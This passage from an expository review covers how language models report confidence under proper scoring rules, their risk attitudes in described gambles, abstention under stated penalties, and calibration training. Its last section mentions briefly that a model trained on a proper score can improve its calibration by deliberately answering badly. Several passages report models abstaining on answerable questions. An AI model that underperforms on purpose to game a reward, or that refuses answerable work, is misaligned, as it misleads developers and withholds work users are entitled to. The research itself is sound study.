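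In their first attempt, Wu and colleagues drew a new threshold for each training example and stated it in the prompt. In preliminary experiments, the model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of 0. They blame the noise from sampling thresholds. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, because a wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 99%, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite.

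Their main method leaves the threshold out of the prompt. The model gives an answer and a confidence r, and a formula works out what it would have earned at every threshold if it had answered whenever t was at most r. The researchers first rescale the points so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

2r − r² for a correct answer and −r² for a wrong one.

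This is the matching mechanism with "my answer is correct" as the event. If winning the prize is worth 1 and losing is worth −1, a ticket with chance t of winning is worth 2t − 1 on average, and the model gets that amount for abstaining. The reward is therefore twice the chance of winning under matching, minus 1. Replacing the ticket with its average value would distort a risk-averse person's reports, but it makes no difference to a learner trained on the average reward.

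The reward also gives the model a reason to answer correctly. If its chance of being right is p, an honest report earns p² on average, which rises with p. Under the plain quadratic score, a model could get full marks by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. In the table, calibration error is a smoothed average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The last column is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

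| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error | Correct answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 0.632 | 71.5% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 36.1% | 0.560 | 78.6% |
| Trained on the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 90.2% |
| Same, with more weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.174 | 85.4% |
| Confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 88.1% |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 70.6% |

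The averaged reward greatly improved the model's stated confidence without making its answers worse. Putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 turns the reward into a version of the log score. The critic is a separate network that the training algorithm uses to predict rewards, so the model does not report the critic's confidence. The critic's confidence was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

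The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model trained on the averaged reward got 5.8% of answers right. Its calibration error was 0.459, compared with 0.821 for the original model, 0.451 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.098 for GPT-5. With so few correct answers, nearly all of this error must come from overconfidence. Its confidence did become a better guide to which answers were right, as a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 70.4% of the time, up from 56.1%.

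Wu and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence in each step of its solution, but could score only the final answer. When they multiplied the step confidences together, a wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step had an overall confidence of 11%, which is reasonable for the whole solution even though 80% is too high for the steps. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence instead encouraged the model to identify the weakest step. This reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.311 to 0.258, as judged by GPT-5, but raised the error for whole solutions from 0.166 to 0.220. The reward is proper only for the overall confidence, so it does not guarantee honest confidence in each step.

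## Language models choosing between gambles

Whether a scoring method produces honest reports depends on how the reporter ranks gambles. Economists have for decades measured how people rank them. Researchers now do the same for language models by describing gambles in a prompt and recording which ones the models choose. If a model treats a score the way it treats a sum of money described in a prompt, its choices indicate how it would misreport its probabilities.

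### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The prompt gave only each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven open-weight models, and each had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, at

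μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. The difference matters in practice. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%. A model prefers the first if its β is below 0.0046, so Qwen 3 8B (0.003) would take it and Ministral 3 8B (0.011) would not.

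Risk aversion should move a model's reported probability toward 50% when the report is scored. If Ministral valued points of score as it valued percentage points of return, and assigned an event a probability of 70%, it would report 68% under a quadratic rule with a maximum of 10 points and 59% under one with a maximum of 40. Under the same assumptions, Qwen would report 69% and 68% respectively.

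Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found much less risk aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. The model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a stated chance of winning, whose expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. It switched sharply between the two where their expected values were equal, and its fitted utility was almost linear in money. A model with these preferences would report its real probabilities under a proper scoring rule. Models that answered without reasoning often barely responded to the expected values.

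Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Buchanan and Foster also let four of their models reason, and all four remained risk averse. The form of the question may matter too. When a question states a sum and the chance of getting it, a model can multiply the two, whereas a standard deviation may prompt it to apply the textbook advice that investors should demand a higher return for more risk.

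### Two axioms called independence

Buchanan and Foster tested whether language models satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option to a menu should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Despite the similar name, this condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing two gambles with a third. The option they added was a portfolio worse than both of the others. Their index equals 1 if the odds stay the same. It averaged 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a value of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

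A reporter can satisfy either condition and violate the other. A rank-dependent reporter violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, but if it always picks the gamble it values most, adding a worse option doesn't change its choice. So low scores on this index suggest that a model's report might depend on which answers the prompt allows, such as five levels of confidence rather than every whole percentage, but they don't predict that reports will cluster at 50%.

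The order of the options also affected choices. The researchers showed seven open-weight models the same pair of portfolios in both orders. The models never chose the same position both times when one portfolio had a higher return and less risk, but they did so in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally good. This is a concern for scoring rules because a model choosing between reports close to the honest one is also choosing between options with almost equal expected scores.

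Tak and colleagues tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom directly by asking models to choose between two gambles, mixing both with the same third gamble, and checking whether the choice changed. They also tested completeness (being able to compare any two options), transitivity and continuity. Overall, models that reasoned before choosing complied with the axioms more often.

The independence test was easy, however. The models had instructions to maximise their money. In the published example, they choose between $30 and $20, then between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with both gambles paying $10 otherwise. The first option is never worse, so even a rank-dependent reporter would pass. Allais's gambles, with no instruction about the goal, would be a harder test.

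Neither study tested reduction. The example from Tak and colleagues presents the mixture as a one-stage gamble, with the final chances already worked out. A direct test could offer the model a choice between a ticket with an 84% chance of a prize and a two-stage gamble that gives an 80% chance of a 96% ticket and a 20% chance of a 36% ticket. The overall chances are equal, so a model that satisfies reduction should be indifferent, and if either option is slightly improved, the model should choose it. Without such a test, a designer has little basis for expecting a model to report honestly under the binarized scoring rule.

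### Uneven weighting, ambiguity and noise

The evidence on probability weighting is mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five language models with 120 people on the Cambridge Gambling Task. In each of 64 rounds, the player sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses which colour hides a coin, and stakes between 5% and 95% of their points. The researchers fitted a model of choice to the results and estimated that all five language models overweighted likely events and underweighted unlikely ones more than people did.

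This is the opposite of the Tversky–Kahneman curve, and it predicts reports that are too extreme. For example, a reporter that squares the odds before weighting the outcomes reports a belief of 70% as 84%. But the estimates may partly reflect how rigidly the models played. They almost always chose the more common colour, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% of their points whatever the odds. A player that maximises its expected points would also choose the more common colour and stake the maximum every time, without distorting any probability.

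Tak and colleagues found almost no distortion in how Qwen3-4B weighted probabilities when it reasoned, which predicts honest reports. Earlier studies cited in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) found that language models overweight small probabilities in described gambles, as people do, which predicts reports too close to 50%. A designer therefore cannot apply one weighting curve to all models.

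Ambiguity aversion looked stronger. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball and let them choose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most of the models nearly always chose the known urn. If worst-case reasoning explains this, it would also pull the probabilities they report under a scoring rule toward 50%.

The urn test doesn't establish why the model chose the known urn or how strongly it preferred it. Only red won, so a model that expected fewer than half the unknown balls to be red would make the same choice. Offering the same bets on black would rule this out. Because the urns were otherwise equally good, even a slight preference would produce the same result. To measure the strength of the preference, researchers would have to raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switched.

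Choices can also be noisy without favouring any particular kind of gamble. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures this with a number α. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αU), where U is its expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high α almost always chooses the best option. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made 300 choices at each of five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. When GPT-4o decided which insurance claims to investigate, α fell by about 25 per unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from 7 to 52. Claude's α showed no clear change on the same task, but the experiment could have reliably detected only a change of about 36 or more.

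Applied to the quadratic score, Helzner's formula predicts that the reports r follow a bell curve centred on the belief p and cut off at 0% and 100%, because the expected score falls with (r − p)². The curve's standard deviation is about 1/√(2α). Claude's average α on the insurance task was about 67, which would give a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Averaging many reports would recover a belief near 50%, but the cut-off would turn a belief of 95% into an average report of 91%. These figures are only an illustration, since Helzner warns against comparing α across tasks.

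The same study found that choices revealed α much more precisely than they revealed the beliefs and utilities behind it, because an error in the beliefs can offset an error in the utilities. An unusual choice therefore doesn't show whether a model holds an odd belief or values the outcomes in an odd way.

### Imitation and wording

In all these estimates, the models may be repeating patterns from human text. Yechiam and Tarabeih examined this with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then favoured sure payments in Tenits, though less strongly when the payment was smaller and choosing it cost them more. The models also copied preferences from uninformative evidence, such as people preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were worth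 the same.

In another experiment, the models read abstracts of papers on loss aversion, which estimated that people weight losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. Models that read a higher estimate showed stronger loss aversion themselves, even though the text described it as a bias. Some of this effect came from following instructions, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. The experiments also described the human behaviour in the prompt, so they provide only indirect evidence about what models learn in training.

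Copied loss aversion could still distort a model's reports. If a model weighted losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and treated the score guaranteed by a report of 50% as its reference point, it would misreport almost exactly as a disappointment-averse reporter that gives disappointing outcomes double weight would.

The St. Petersburg game gives stronger evidence that cautious answers can be superficial. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The expected prize is infinite, but people offer little to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on the game. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 named a finite price, with a median of $10. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models named its expected value of $21.

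The shorter game is never better than the original, because it only removes the largest prizes. Yet these figures imply that at least twelve models offered more for the shorter game. No stable attitude to risk explains that, whether from curved utility or uneven weighting. More likely, the models gave the usual human answer for the famous original but calculated an answer for the shorter game. When asked to answer as a human would, the models often bid less, but most of these patterns remained.

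Ordinary changes of wording also move the estimates. Buchanan and Foster repeated their test with the same portfolios in a compact table and in a reworded prompt, and also with reasoning allowed:

| Model | β, original prompt | β, compact table | β, reworded | β, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
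| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Llama was clearly risk averse under the original prompt and almost risk neutral with the table. Qwen hardly changed. Emotional prompts can have a larger effect. Tak and colleagues found that models told to act mildly afraid never gambled.

Even if a model's aversion to risk is only imitated, it would distort reports as much as any other. The instability of these attitudes is a greater problem, because a correction based on Llama's choices under one prompt could be wrong for reports collected with another.

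### Must capable systems satisfy the axioms?

Some writers on AI safety expect these departures to disappear as systems become more capable. They argue that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that leaves it worse off by its own standards, and that advanced systems will learn to avoid such strategies.

Allais's gambles show how this could happen. Take a rank-dependent agent with γ = 0.61 and linear utility that holds L4, a 34% chance of $2,400:

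1. It values L4 at $815 and L3, a 33% chance of $2,500, at $836, so it pays $10 to swap L4 for L3.
2. It learns whether the ticket is one of the first 34. If so, L3 is now a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, which it values at only $2,105.
3. It pays another $10 to swap this for a sure $2,400.

The agent now has what L4 would have paid, minus $20. If the ticket was not one of the first 34, the agent gets nothing, as it would have under L4, and has lost $10.

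EJT replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows such losses to be inevitable for every agent that does not maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem characterises the preferences that expected utility can represent, and is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments, which are based on bad trades, need further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

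EJT concentrates on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. They might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This rule never makes them act against a preference, because they do not prefer the egg alone to the album. EJT adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms all assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

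The reply is weaker for an agent with complete preferences that violate independence. In the Allais example, EJT's rule would make the agent keep the 33-in-34 chance when it would rather have the sure $2,400. The agent could also foresee the second swap and refuse the first. Either way it avoids the loss, so this money pump works only on an agent that makes each choice without considering later ones. A single scored report involves no series of trades, so it would not expose the agent to this loss.

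Incomplete preferences would affect scored reports differently from ambiguity aversion. Suppose a reporter considers every probability from 60% to 80%, and prefers one report to another only if its expected score is at least as high under all of those probabilities and higher under some. Under the quadratic score, this reporter could give any probability in that range, whereas an ambiguity-averse reporter would give 60%.

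The experiments so far partly support the optimists. Reasoning made models follow the axioms more often, but Qwen3-4B still strongly preferred the known urn when it reasoned. Better reasoning may therefore remove only some departures from the axioms.

### Described gambles and training rewards

The models in these experiments never received the money. In one transcript from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

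A model's choices between hypothetical gambles also do not show how it treats its training reward, because the training algorithm determines the attitude to risk in training. A model that avoids risky gambles in a prompt could still learn to report its real probability if the algorithm maximises the average of a proper score, while a model that appears risk neutral could learn to give safe reports if the algorithm penalises variable rewards.

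Training can also change how a model chooses between described gambles. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0001 and another toward a β of 0.0045. They estimated β at 0.00009 for the first version and 0.0046 for the second, using portfolio choices that were not in the training data.

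## Language models told how they will be scored

A prompt can also tell a model how its answers will be scored. If the model maximised that score, a developer could obtain honest probabilities without retraining it. In most experiments, though, models barely react to the size of the stated penalty. Some frontier models react more, but not by the amount needed to maximise the score.

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give credit only for correct answers, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". They suggest stating a threshold t and the scoring rule in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Wu and colleagues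 later adapted this scheme for training. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties and explained them in the instructions.

If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so the model should answer only then. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe the same choice using a reward for abstaining. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, so answering earns p on average, compared with t for abstaining.

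### A threshold score is one piece of a proper score

A model's decision to answer or not at one threshold shows only whether its probability is above or below that threshold. Testing the model at every threshold would reveal the probability itself, which is the threshold where it stops answering.

As in Schervish's account, a proper score is a weighted sum of the scores from all these decisions. With equal weights, the sum rewards reports in the same way as the quadratic score.

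A model that ignores the threshold in effect reports 100% if it answers at every threshold and 0% if it always abstains. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, an honest report has an expected quadratic score of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a report of 100% and 0.40 for a report of 0%.

### Penalties that change very little

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models with a framework called RiskEval. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ), so the threshold ranged from 9% to 99%. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Neither the abstention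 rate nor the average stated confidence changed much with the penalty.

The researchers then used the model's stated confidence to decide whether it answered or abstained, instead of leaving that decision to the model. They kept its original answers but counted an answer only if the confidence reached the threshold. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled to be comparable across penalties, and always abstaining would score 0.

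| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

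All ten models scored higher when the rule decided whether to answer, so their stated confidence contained information that they did not use when deciding for themselves. But none scored above zero, and a model that never answered would have done better. On a test this hard, much of the gain comes from answering less often. The remaining losses come from overconfidence, because a wrong answer stated with 95% confidence still passes a threshold of 91%. Wang and colleagues also found gains at lower penalties and on the easier tests.

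Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability may differ from its stated confidence and fit its decisions better. But answering nearly everything at a penalty of 100 would be justified only if that probability were above 99% for nearly every answer.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same pattern in 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. With stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time loses about 9 points per question. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards only correct answers, which makes any answer at least as good as none.

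### Separating the threshold from the wording

A model might abstain more because of how the prompt describes abstention, whatever the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. All of them answered short factual questions. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule in the words of Kalai and colleagues, and others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

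| Prompt | No threshold | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. Other wording changes also had large effects. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Giving the model permission to say "I don't know", without any threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

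One model's abstention rate was 93%, which left little room for it to rise. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and a higher threshold still raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed belief could explain. If a model's probability for an answer stays the same, the model should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. With the rule alone, such reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% across model versions. The threshold itself might have changed the model's belief, and some reversals may be noise. The count also depends on how researchers identify an abstention. When Moon counted only explicit refusals in the first sentence as abstentions, reversals occurred on 32% to 54% of questions for the versions of OLMo 3 and on at most 2.3% for the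 other models.

With the "I abstain" line, these reversals nearly disappeared. The decisions were then mostly consistent with assigning almost every answer a probability below 50% of being right. For example, at a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, and when forced to answer them, it was right only 32% of the time. Flat abstention alone therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the threshold, because the model may assign a low probability to nearly all its answers.

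To tell these explanations apart, Moon supplied the probability. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the threshold rule. The model then either gave the answer or abstained. Moon's measure of the response is 1 if the model follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. When the prompt left out the question and answer and described the same choice in general terms, the average rose to 0.182.

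This is good evidence against the idea that the models lacked only an estimate of their own accuracy. The evidence is less clear for two of the four models, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. A model could also follow the rule when given a probability but barely apply it to its own answers. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored 0.46 on this test, but a higher threshold raised its abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 points.

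As in RiskEval, applying the threshold outside the model could help. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, then used examples of correct and incorrect answers to convert the probability the model gave to "true" into an estimate of accuracy. With a rule based on this estimate, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, and 71% of those answers were right. On the scale where abstaining earns t, the rule scored 0.092 points per question more than always abstaining, compared with 0.025 for the "I abstain" prompt. At a threshold of 75%, the rule and the prompt did not clearly differ. When the conversion was based on examples from a different set of questions, the rule sometimes scored worse than always abstaining.

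### Models that respond to a stated score

Frontier models have shown clearer responses. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. Telling them that an abstention would earn half as much as a correct answer also raised their average scores. The table gives these on the equivalent penalty scale, where a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a mistake loses 1:

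| Model | Score without the rule in the prompt | Score with the rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

At thresholds of 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. They shifted toward abstaining but still answered too often. A model can also abstain too often. Moon notes that in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

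In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a prompt with three parts: announced payoffs, a request for its confidence, and general principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The model answered 56% of questions about mostly obscure facts, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Removing the principles instead raised the share it answered to 68%, so a few sentences with no numbers had more than half the effect of the payoffs.

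The researchers also tried extreme payoffs, without the principles. After each abstention they made the model guess, to see whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores R, a wrong one loses β and an abstention scores γ, a model that maximises its expected score should answer when its probability of being correct exceeds (γ + β)/(R + β). The table compares this threshold with what GPT-5 mini did.

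| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold for answering | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

The model's behaviour hardly changed when the penalty rose from 1 to 100, although it should then have declined almost every question. Increasing the reward for abstaining had a much stronger effect. But even when that reward was 40 times the reward for a correct answer, the model still answered 68% of the questions it had the right answer to.

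This difference might help explain why models responded to Kalai and colleagues' prompts, which offered a reward for abstaining, but not to RiskEval's penalties. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models performed similarly when Kalai and colleagues tried a version with penalties on a small scale. Moon also used the reward version, and the small open models did not respond to the size of the reward.

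Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models designs for loaded beams and spinning disks, some of them physically impossible. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 9, and "cannot solve" would score 0. They also told the models to answer only if they were more than 90% confident. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and Claude Opus 5 rejected all 18, up from 9. Neither rejected any of the possible disks.

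Only the result for Opus 4.8 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The prompt also made some models too cautious, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 possible beams. Yang and Wang used a single penalty, and their prompt drew attention to the option of declining, so the improvement could come from that reminder, as it did in Moon's experiments, rather than from the 9 points.

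Training with penalties has a more reliable effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The copy trained without a penalty answered about 15% of puzzles wrongly. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 answered fewer than 2% wrongly, and abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easier ones. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut another small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its abstention rate to 34%.

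Each of these copies had learned a single penalty, so it did not need to read the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on all the penalties and stated the current one in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. A model trained only on the average penalty did slightly better, which suggests that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent gain from training Qwen3-14B on threshold rewards.

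Learned abstention can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when asked to keep its reply to a few words.

### Ignoring a score is not an attitude to risk

Risk-averse and rank-dependent reporters both respond to the score, so failing to maximise expected utility does not by itself explain flat abstention. The table gives the probability of being right above which each reporter would answer. It uses the version of the rule that scores a correct answer 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0.

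| Stated threshold | Maximises expected score | Square-root utility | Rank-dependent, linear utility, γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The last two reporters abstain more often than the first, but all three become more cautious as the threshold rises. With fixed beliefs, none of them would answer a question it had declined at a lower threshold. They would also all abstain if abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, because any reporter that prefers a higher score would do so, whatever its attitude to risk and however it weighted probabilities.

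A model that does not respond to the stated score may still follow a pattern that its training rewarded, such as always giving an answer. But it is not maximising that score, so the theorem on proper scoring rules does not guarantee anything about what it will report. Changing the payoffs to allow for risk aversion or uneven weighting would not help, because the model isn't using the payoffs. People in the experiments of Danz and colleagues did respond to their incentives, since they misreported more when they saw the details.

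The model's report may still be accurate. The chance that an answer is right does not depend on the penalty for a mistake, so an honest reporter would state the same confidence at every penalty, as the models in RiskEval roughly did. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 47 percentage points for every model. Reports must therefore be compared with the right answers to show whether they are accurate, even when they are consistent.

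Payoffs can also change a model's stated confidence without giving it any incentive to be honest. In the I-CALM experiment, the payoffs depended only on whether GPT-5 mini answered and whether it was right, not on the confidence it stated. Including them in the prompt still reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.17 to 0.10. This kind of improvement comes from how the text affects the model, so we can't predict it from whether a scoring rule is proper.

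Yang and Wang's results show that models can judge designs accurately without being told how they will be scored. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones when the prompt mentioned no points. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when the prompt asked for a full set of calculations. When asked only whether each design was feasible, it rejected all 40 and accepted every possible one. Neither prompt involved a payoff, so the form of the question alone changed whether the model's answer reflected a judgement it was able to make.

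## Language models trained on a proper score

Models barely respond to a score described in a prompt, but a developer can use the score as the training reward. Training then makes high-scoring reports more likely, so the model doesn't need to read the rule or work out the best report. This has made small models much better calibrated on the kinds of questions they trained on, but has improved their calibration less on other kinds. But a model trained this way that chooses its own answer can also improve its calibration by answering badly on purpose.

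### Why the usual rewards leave models overconfident

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does not correct overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. When asked for its confidence afterwards, the model nearly always gave at least 90%. On six other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

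*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, making its right answers more likely also makes its confident answers more likely. This raises average confidence when it should fall. The argument treats the model's current accuracy as fixed, but rising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. That probably explains why calibration error on HotpotQA itself fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose from 40% to 63%.

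Training on human preferences can directly reward overconfidence. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random confidence ratings, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low, to about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy of the same worse answer higher 2,598 times and the low-confidence copy higher 374 times. The table gives the results as percentages. Its last column is for a version of the Llama 3 reward model that the researchers fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones.

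| Choice | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer over worse, no confidence given | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| High confidence over low, same better answer | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence over low, same worse answer | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Confident worse answer over unconfident better one | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

Leng and colleagues also measured the calibration of a language model trained with these scores. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.44 before preference training and 0.47 after it. The error reached 0.55 when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts also asked for a confidence rating. This increase is good evidence that the reward model's bias matters, because the bias can directly affect only answers that state a confidence. With the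 repaired reward model, the error was 0.43.

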